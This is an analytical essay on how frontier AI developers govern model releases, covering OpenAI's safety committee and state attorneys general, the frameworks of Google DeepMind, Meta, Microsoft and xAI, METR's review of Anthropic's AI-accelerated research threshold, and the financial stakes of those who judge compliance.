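In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified under oath that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for information before a final review had ended up delaying a model. He said the company had not pushed back.

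His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what management sends it. It suggests that members sometimes wait for evidence before they agree, which is the less burdensome remedy in the model above. The committee can evidently delay a launch by asking questions, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can go ahead without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group.

The delays' effect on the company is less clear, because the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Two delays of a few days would mean much less than two of several months. The company's acceptance of a request also doesn't show what would happen if it refused one. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

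OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, four months after Kolter's testimony, so this decision was not one of the two he mentioned. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed it to concerns raised by the company's researchers. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the committee was involved.

The committee does not appear to publish its decisions or its reasons. Christiano wrote when he joined that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge the committee that way, but it could name the models it has delayed and describe what the company had to fix, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

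### What the attorneys general can see and enforce

Under the memorandum, California's attorney general can meet senior company managers every quarter and members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. Members of the Safety and Security Committee aren't required to attend, although they know the most about that committee's decisions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also planned to monitor OpenAI every quarter, alongside California's office, according to Delaware Public Media (2025).

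OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority. It must give 21 days' notice of certain larger changes, such as a change of control of the company, and the attorney general can hire experts to review them at the foundation's expense. OpenAI doesn't have to notify either state before launching a model, so an attorney general might learn about a dangerous release at the same time as the public.

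If OpenAI took away the committee's veto, California could sue in San Francisco Superior Court and would have a strong case. It would be much harder to act against a committee that kept its veto but never used it. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. They would have to prove that the committee acted for those reasons, probably from confidential discussions among people who knew they were supposed to consider only the mission.

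Even so, OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage over Anthropic's trust, which only the company and certain stockholders can enforce. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Jennings said in 2025, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit." Neither she nor California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, appears to have sued OpenAI under the agreements so far.

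The veto also depends on future attorneys general, because California and OpenAI can end their memorandum by mutual consent. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement because its structure made it hard to go public at a good price. OpenAI's finance chief has told employees that the company will be public in 2027 or sooner.

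## Safety councils at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch that the chief executive wants. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also have safety frameworks, but none of the four names a body outside management with that power:

| Company and date of framework | Who approves a release | How staff can report a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The "appropriate governance function" | No channel named |
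| Meta, April 2026 | The Chief AI Officer, supported by the Director of Alignment and Risk | A protocol still in development |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Executive Officers or their delegates | Existing internal channels, with an anonymous option |
| xAI, June 2026 | Nobody named | No channel for breaches, though "employee escalation" can flag incidents |

These appear to be the latest versions. The first three companies promise not to release a dangerous model without the approval in the table, so the decision binds the teams that build the models. None of them explains who appoints and can remove the people who decide, or whether the chief executive can overrule them.

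### Google's unnamed function

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google may release a model that reaches one of these levels only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. In April 2026, Google added a three-sentence section on governance, in which it calls its structure "well-established and comprehensive" but doesn't name any council or officer.

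The earlier version 2.0, published in February 2025, was more specific. It included an AGI Safety Council among the bodies that could review Google's plans for dangerous models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Google names some of its governance bodies in other documents. Google (2026) wrote that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and that an AGI Futures Council complements the launch forums. The council's members are senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google DeepMind (2025) also described a Responsibility and Safety Council that monitors new risks and reviews safety assessments. Outsiders have to guess which body is the "appropriate governance function", but for most releases it is probably the Launch Review forum.

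Google's framework gives whoever applies it so much discretion that its rules are hard to break. For a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks, Google recommends security strong enough to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals. But it can accept weaker security if it judges the level adequate for other reasons, for example because rivals protect similar models no better. The governance function can also let a small group of trusted testers use a model without the usual assessment of its dangerous abilities.

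Google assesses at least once a year whether it has followed the framework, and its "corporate governance bodies" review the result. Google doesn't promise to publish the assessment. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed several of the April changes but called the governance section thin, with too little accountability to anyone outside the company.

### When did Google release Gemini 2.5 Pro?

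On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer summarises its safety tests. Within days anyone could use the model for free. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had already tested the model for safety but considered the release "experimental", and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

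Google published a short card in mid-April and a fuller one later that month. The model became generally available in June.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other developers had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The developers had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be open about how they did so. The parliamentarians asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models go through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

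Both sides could agree on every date and still disagree about whether Google was late. Suppose that a full report is due on the day of deployment:

| Meaning of "deployed" | Date for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's fuller card was |
|---|---|---|
| The public can use the model | March 2025 | About a month late |
| The model is generally available | June 2025 | More than a month early |

Google's reading has some merit. Early users find problems, so a report written before they start may be out of date by the time the product is finished, and the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing anything. But calling a model "experimental" doesn't make it less useful to someone who wants to misuse it. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases, and it is hard to read "public release" as excluding a model anyone can open in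 a browser.

The parliamentarians interpreted the wording better, but this made little difference because nobody had the authority to rule on either promise. Google was therefore able to interpret its own promise and conclude that it had kept it.

Google has since defined an external deployment, in its April 2026 framework, as any release to people outside Google, even a small private one. By that definition, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. The definition affects when Google has to test a model but not when it has to publish the results, so Google could test its next model on time, publish the results months later and still comply with the framework.

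California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. Sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, and a company could argue that this exception covers an "experimental" release. Unlike in 2025, the state's attorney general could take the company to court over such a release.

### Two officers at Meta

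Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk first rate how dangerous a model would be without protections. Their rating determines which security measures and other protections the model needs. Once staff have added these and assessed the remaining risk, the two can ask for more tests, require more protections or approve the release.

The framework is inconsistent about whose approval a release needs. One passage lets either officer approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. On both readings, the director can't block a release that the Chief AI Officer wants. The director also works under the Chief AI Officer, and so is in a weak position to object.

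Meta also requires a company-wide review before any launch to verify that the protections are in place, and an internal governance team periodically examines how the company manages risk. The board of directors oversees compliance in general, but Meta doesn't give it a vote on releases.

Meta is still developing its protocol for employees to report breaches. They will be able to report anonymously and will get updates on their reports. But every report will reach the governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the director, so an employee who reported a skipped test would be complaining to the people who approved the launch. Meta has announced no exception like the one Anthropic makes for reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer.

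Meta promises to publish more of its reasoning. For each frontier release, it says it will issue a preparedness report with its test results, its reasons for going ahead and the internal processes that led to the recommendation. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced such a report for its model Muse Spark, which the company had found was not autonomous enough to be difficult to control.

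Meta has also settled in advance when a limited release needs a full safety report, a question Google answered only afterwards, through a spokesperson. Meta may try a model on a limited share of its users after a preliminary safety assessment, and the full report comes with the wider release. People may think this rule is too lenient, but they can read it beforehand.

### Microsoft's executives and auditors

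Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a title OpenAI later used too, staff score a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. They must reduce any high or critical score to medium or lower before release. They then write a recommendation arguing that they have done this, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use it safely.

Microsoft's Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out everything the model can do, which should discourage half-hearted testing. But unlike the board Microsoft once shared with OpenAI, these officers all answer to one company, which wants to sell the product.

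On paper, Microsoft has the most complete set of internal checks of the four:

- Internal auditors and the board oversee the framework. Microsoft describes the audit as independent.
- Experts from outside the team that built the model decide whether to bring in external testers.
- Employees can report concerns about the framework anonymously, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation.
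- The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them.

Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, which makes it stronger than anything left in Anthropic's policy. However, Microsoft itself decides what counts as sufficient, which weakens the promise.

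Auditors also need a rule to check against, and some risks don't have one yet. Microsoft tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it is still researching how to test for them and hasn't set thresholds for either. An auditor could confirm that the research is happening, but not that a particular model was safe enough on either risk.

### xAI and the missing judge

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, joined Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026, and some reports now call it SpaceXAI. In its framework of 30 June, xAI (2026) promises to go ahead with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". The sentence has no subject, and the rest of the framework doesn't supply one.

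xAI's governance section is two sentences long. It mentions internal structures and continuing legal and compliance reviews, but doesn't identify who carries them out. It assigns "risk owners" to watch for incidents and deal with them, but doesn't name their posts. Because xAI doesn't identify who decides whether to release each model, an outsider can't check who appoints, pays or can remove that person.

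Staff turnover makes it riskier to leave safety duties unassigned. Half of xAI's founding team had left by February, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). When a company assigns a duty to a named office, the next person to hold that office takes it over. Otherwise, the duty may lapse when the person doing it leaves.

In the previous version of its framework, from December, xAI (2025) said it was setting out quantitative thresholds. The June version still refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but gives no figures for them, so outsiders also have less to check.

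So what can an outsider check?

| Question | Can an outsider find out? |
|---|---|
| Does Grok refuse to help make a chemical weapon? | Yes, by asking it |
| Has xAI changed its framework? | Yes, by comparing versions |
| Did xAI carry out its yearly risk assessment? | Only if xAI chooses to publish it |
| Who found the risk acceptable? | No |
| How much risk is acceptable? | No |

Almost no outside evidence can prove that xAI broke its promise. The test in the first row, for example, measures Grok's behaviour, not xAI's compliance. If a researcher found a simple trick that got Grok to explain how to make a nerve agent, xAI could fix the problem and say that it had judged the remaining risk acceptable. That judgement might be terrible, but the researcher couldn't show that it broke the framework.

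Nolan (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that other leading developers normally publish. xAI said that it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details, so outsiders could not tell whether the tests were thorough or whether Grok 4 had passed them.

### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, grades developers twice a year. For its summer 2026 index, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The experts applied absolute standards and did not grade on a curve. Two of the areas concern internal governance:

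| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 1.32 | D |
| xAI | F | D | 0.65 | D |

The institute didn't grade Microsoft. Since the winter edition, Meta's overall grade has risen to a D+ and xAI's has fallen to an F, while Google DeepMind's is still a C.

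Three of the governance grade's four indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company has published, how good the policy is, and how the company treats people who speak up. The fourth is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. The grade is therefore less about who judges compliance than its name suggests. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also mentioned complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

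The reviewers discussed decision-making mainly under safety frameworks, where the indicators cover who owns each risk, who can challenge a decision and who audits the process. They found no audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. They also couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without top executives' agreement. The institute recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit.

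These grades are useful for broad comparisons, but small differences mean little. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, some didn't grade every area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also relied mostly on public documents and on a survey that xAI didn't answer, so it couldn't always distinguish a company with poor safeguards from one that says little about them.

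xAI's grade for its framework is already out of date, and was when it appeared. The institute assessed the version from August 2025, which xAI had replaced in December and replaced again in June. Reviewers had complained that nothing in the August version linked a crossed threshold to a decision about release. xAI has since promised not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable, which answers part of that complaint. But the reviewers had also objected that the company named no decision-maker, auditor or oversight body, and it still doesn't.

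## Anthropic's 2026 judgement on AI-accelerated research and METR's review

Graders who work from public documents can't tell whether a company has judged its own models correctly. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let the evaluator METR check one such judgement from the inside. Anthropic had decided in August that AI had not sped up its research enough to cross a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). On 5 November METR replied that the speed-up was plausibly large enough, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

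### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, with automated research as a plausible cause of much of the doubling. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. For the second way, the trend must also look likely to lead to even faster progress.

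Doubling progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives an example in the policy. In an ordinary year, a developer might use three times as much computing power and improve its algorithms' efficiency threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. To double its rate of progress, it would have to fit two such years into one:

> 9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still grows threefold, efficiency has to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3) instead of threefold. That is three ordinary years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3), so researchers have to find better methods three times as fast.

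Tripling the pace of discovery would require researchers to work more than three times as fast, because they also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. The pace of discovery then grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, put the requirement at roughly four to nine times, and perhaps ten once researchers have used up the easier ideas. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, similarly estimated that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make progress only 1.75 times as fast.

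In February, Anthropic described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean either doubled productivity or doubled progress. After readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic specified in April that it meant progress, and called the edit a clarification. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. That would be six times the speedup required if the threshold were doubled productivity, but by her reasoning it is roughly what doubled progress requires.

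### A correct verdict on weak evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the earlier research threshold, an assessment it acknowledged was subjective. In its Risk Report that month, the company concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research.

METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it.

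METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Weak evidence did no harm here because the model was apparently well short of full automation, but it would be much more dangerous in a close case.

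Other researchers would have struggled to do this review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through earlier work with Anthropic. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### Just under two

In August, Anthropic again decided that it had not reached the threshold, but wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment", as SiliconANGLE reported. It also had an unreleased model that appeared stronger than its best public one. It did not plan to release that model but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

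The public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, compared in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), gave different impressions of how close the speed-up from AI was to a factor of two. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

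METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than Anthropic's "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

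METR's conclusion was therefore closer to what Anthropic had written privately than to what it had told the public. The public wording wasn't false if the central estimate was right, but it fits an acceleration of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97. Readers couldn't know that the company considered the threshold within its margin of error.

The August verdict has a further problem. The threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed, and the policy doesn't specify how far ahead to look. Suppose progress runs at 1.6 times the old rate in June, 1.8 in September and 2.0 in December, and the company forecasts this correctly. It crosses the threshold in June if it looks six months ahead, in September if it looks three months ahead, and in December if it waits to observe the doubling. With an indicator at 1.97 in the summer, Anthropic could reasonably have said that it expected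 a doubling, which is the ground it used in November.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to investigate, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so they depended heavily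 on figures that Anthropic supplied.

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
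| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

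The interval extends well to either side of two, so these numbers can't establish whether Anthropic had crossed a line at exactly two, though they make it hard to rule out. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken at face value, that means AI added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the earlier rate, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times that rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so Anthropic was not close to crossing the threshold by replacing its researchers outright.

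Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that adding the latest unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone with access only to public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. Mowshowitz also observed that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

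The figures apply to well-specified tasks, where a tester can easily tell whether an answer is right. METR was uncertain how well the figures apply to messier work. Many of Anthropic's tests are also becoming so easy that they can't distinguish one strong model from another.

### What METR could not print

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's findings. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

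Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress could help a rival do the same. But the best evidence about the danger of AI-accelerated research will nearly always be commercially valuable, so the same reason could justify withholding almost all of it. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and said that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

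Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication entirely but made no redactions. However, that team had seen only the internal Risk Report and called its review relatively lightweight. The November team learned much more but could publish a smaller share of what it knew.

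METR also reported a possible conflict of interest. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Evaluators and AI companies hire from the same small group of experts, so such conflicts will probably recur.

### The announcement of 10 November

In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November the company amended its prospectus again and said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

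A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) argued that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. That is right, but the distinction may affect what Anthropic has to do next.

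METR's review may have helped change Anthropic's mind, but it may not have been the only cause. Anthropic must have read METR's findings before publication in order to redact them, so it probably knew that an outsider was about to question its August verdict. It also had its own data, and it had a separate reason to be careful because it was issuing a prospectus, and investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. The reason Anthropic gave for the change also let it avoid saying that the August verdict was wrong.

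The announcement gives some support to Anthropic's argument for the February rewrite, that a company will more readily declare a threshold crossed if doing so doesn't oblige it to stop. Anthropic declared this one crossed nine days before its shares began trading, when it might have preferred to say nothing.

### When external review becomes compulsory

The main procedural consequence of crossing the threshold is external review. Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer examine a Risk Report if the report meets two conditions:

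- It covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research.
- Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the public version, so that its readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions.

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, and apparently any one of them deciding so is enough to require a review. This is a good design because the trustees could require a review that both executives would rather avoid. It would be hard to argue that readers can judge for themselves if Anthropic withholds the same kind of evidence from its next report as it did from METR's assessment.

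The first condition is less secure. Anthropic has declared that the company met the threshold but that its newest released model did not, so it could publish a heavily redacted report and say that none of the models in it is highly capable. That would be a poor reading of the policy, which defines a doubling by the pace of progress and not by what any single model can do. If only individual models counted, a company might meet this part of the threshold without ever triggering the review. But the RSO interprets the policy, and nobody outside Anthropic can overrule him.

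Anthropic adds to the confusion in the policy's summary table of plans for companies past this threshold, where it promises Risk Reports "subject to external review" without mentioning redactions. The table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, according to a footnote, so the narrower rule applies.

The required review does not appear to have happened by early December 2026. METR reviewed the August report before Anthropic's announcement, so the new finding can't have triggered those reviews. Anthropic must publish its next Risk Report by about mid-February 2027, six months after the last one. The safety document for Mythos 5.2 doesn't count, because the rule covers Risk Reports, not the documents that accompany each new model.

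A compulsory review would be broader than METR's because outside reviewers would together have to cover every section. Anthropic could withhold material from them only for legal reasons. Anthropic would ask for their comments within 30 days, whereas METR's review of the research section appeared almost twelve weeks after the August report. The reviewers would also have to say whether Anthropic had balanced secrecy and openness reasonably. They would still have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public might see little more of the evidence than it did in November.

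The trustees could take the simpler option of requesting an external review, which they can do whether or not any model has crossed the threshold. The argument over "highly capable" would then be irrelevant.

### The pretraining delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

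The RSP does not appear to have required this. Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations involving highly capable models:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Did it apply in November? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead | Probably not, since Amodei said leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart |
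| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety | Delay until its own protections are at least as good | Probably not, since such evidence about every competitor would be very hard to obtain |

Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and it made clear in April that it remains free to do so. Amodei used that freedom and went further than the company's October prospectus had suggested, since Mowshowitz had read it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

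The delay is therefore good evidence that a company may do more than its rules require, but it doesn't show how the company would treat a burdensome rule. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, so the company also judges when the delay can end. An outsider who thought Anthropic's security was still too weak could not make it wait.

People disagree about how much the delay achieves. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but the forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought it far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown and an international agreement. The group would prefer to pause AI research and development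 as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the effort is serious. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though other news may have moved them.

### The limits of an invited judge

METR gave the public a second opinion on a close judgement and revealed that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. It could show this difference only because it had access to the private report, and a staff survey or public benchmark would not have revealed it.

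But METR had no power over the investigation itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but METR could only report the change. METR is funded by donations and doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it can't do this kind of work without Anthropic's permission. It also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access.

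METR also could not require Anthropic to correct the August report, strengthen its protections or delay a model. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress subpoena the unredacted findings. A subpoena would at least let an outside body see the evidence without the company's consent.

In his November essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. He also wanted the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Under such a law, an evaluator who found that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July would not have had to wait for the company to agree.

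## Money at stake for the people who judge compliance

METR took no payment for checking Anthropic's August verdict on AI-accelerated research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), approved that verdict under the company's rules, and each owns about $20 billion of Anthropic's shares. Few people who judge compliance at other developers have that much at stake, but almost all depend on those developers for their pay.

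### Who owns what

Anthropic had to disclose its founders' holdings before it could sell shares to the public. According to S-1 figures reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Amodei had 240.6 million shares on 30 September and Kaplan had 242.4 million, or about 1.4% of the company each. Each founder then sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) valued each founder's remaining shares at about $20 billion, at the 20 November price of $85 a share.

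Amodei's salary is tiny by comparison. It rose to $1.4 million in July (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). In 2026 Anthropic also granted him about 2.9 million restricted stock units, which turn into shares over several years if he stays at the company. At $85 a share, they are worth about $250 million. The filing's pay tables leave out Kaplan, whom Anthropic doesn't count as an executive officer, but the company says it pays all its co-founders equally.

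Losing unvested shares would hardly hurt a founder with $20 billion, but a future Responsible Scaling Officer who rose through the staff might forfeit most of their wealth by resigning over a launch or losing the job for opposing it. Outsiders can't tell how much the specialists who draft Anthropic's Risk Reports have at stake, since a prospectus doesn't have to list ordinary employees' holdings.

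OpenAI discloses less. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that it filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026. Its employees clearly own a lot of it. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion. Staff had sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. Members of the Safety Advisory Group are employees and presumably own shares too, but OpenAI has not published their holdings. Sam Altman, who decides on launches after hearing the group's advice, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company.

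OpenAI does not appear to have published what equity the members of its board's Safety and Security Committee hold, though Christiano says he has none. Even without equity, Adam D'Angelo could have a commercial interest in a launch, because he runs Quora, whose Poe app sells access to OpenAI's models.

Anthropic is much stricter with outsiders. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic won't let an organisation with a financial interest in the company review a Risk Report. The individual reviewers and all their superiors can't have a financial interest either, or a relative, romantic partner or housemate who works at Anthropic.

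Amodei and Kaplan approve the same reports, and both would fail the financial test. Amodei would also fail the family test because his sister is Anthropic's president. The company evidently believes that such ties can distort a review, and they seem at least as likely to distort an approval.

### If a delay cost 1%

Suppose Amodei finds that a model's protections fall short of the policy, and the resulting delay lowers Anthropic's value by 1%. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows what such a delay would cost. After the offering he had about 237.3 million shares, so his loss on paper would be:

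> 237.3 million × $85 × 1% = $202 million

That is 144 years of his salary, though the true loss would be slightly smaller because his holding includes some stock options. In *Tumey v. Ohio*, the Supreme Court worried about a mayor who earned $12 for each conviction.

A founder who is used to larger swings might barely notice a 1% fall, though. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day and were down to $85 the next afternoon, which cost Amodei roughly $2.8 billion on paper, 14 times as much as the delay in the example would cost him.

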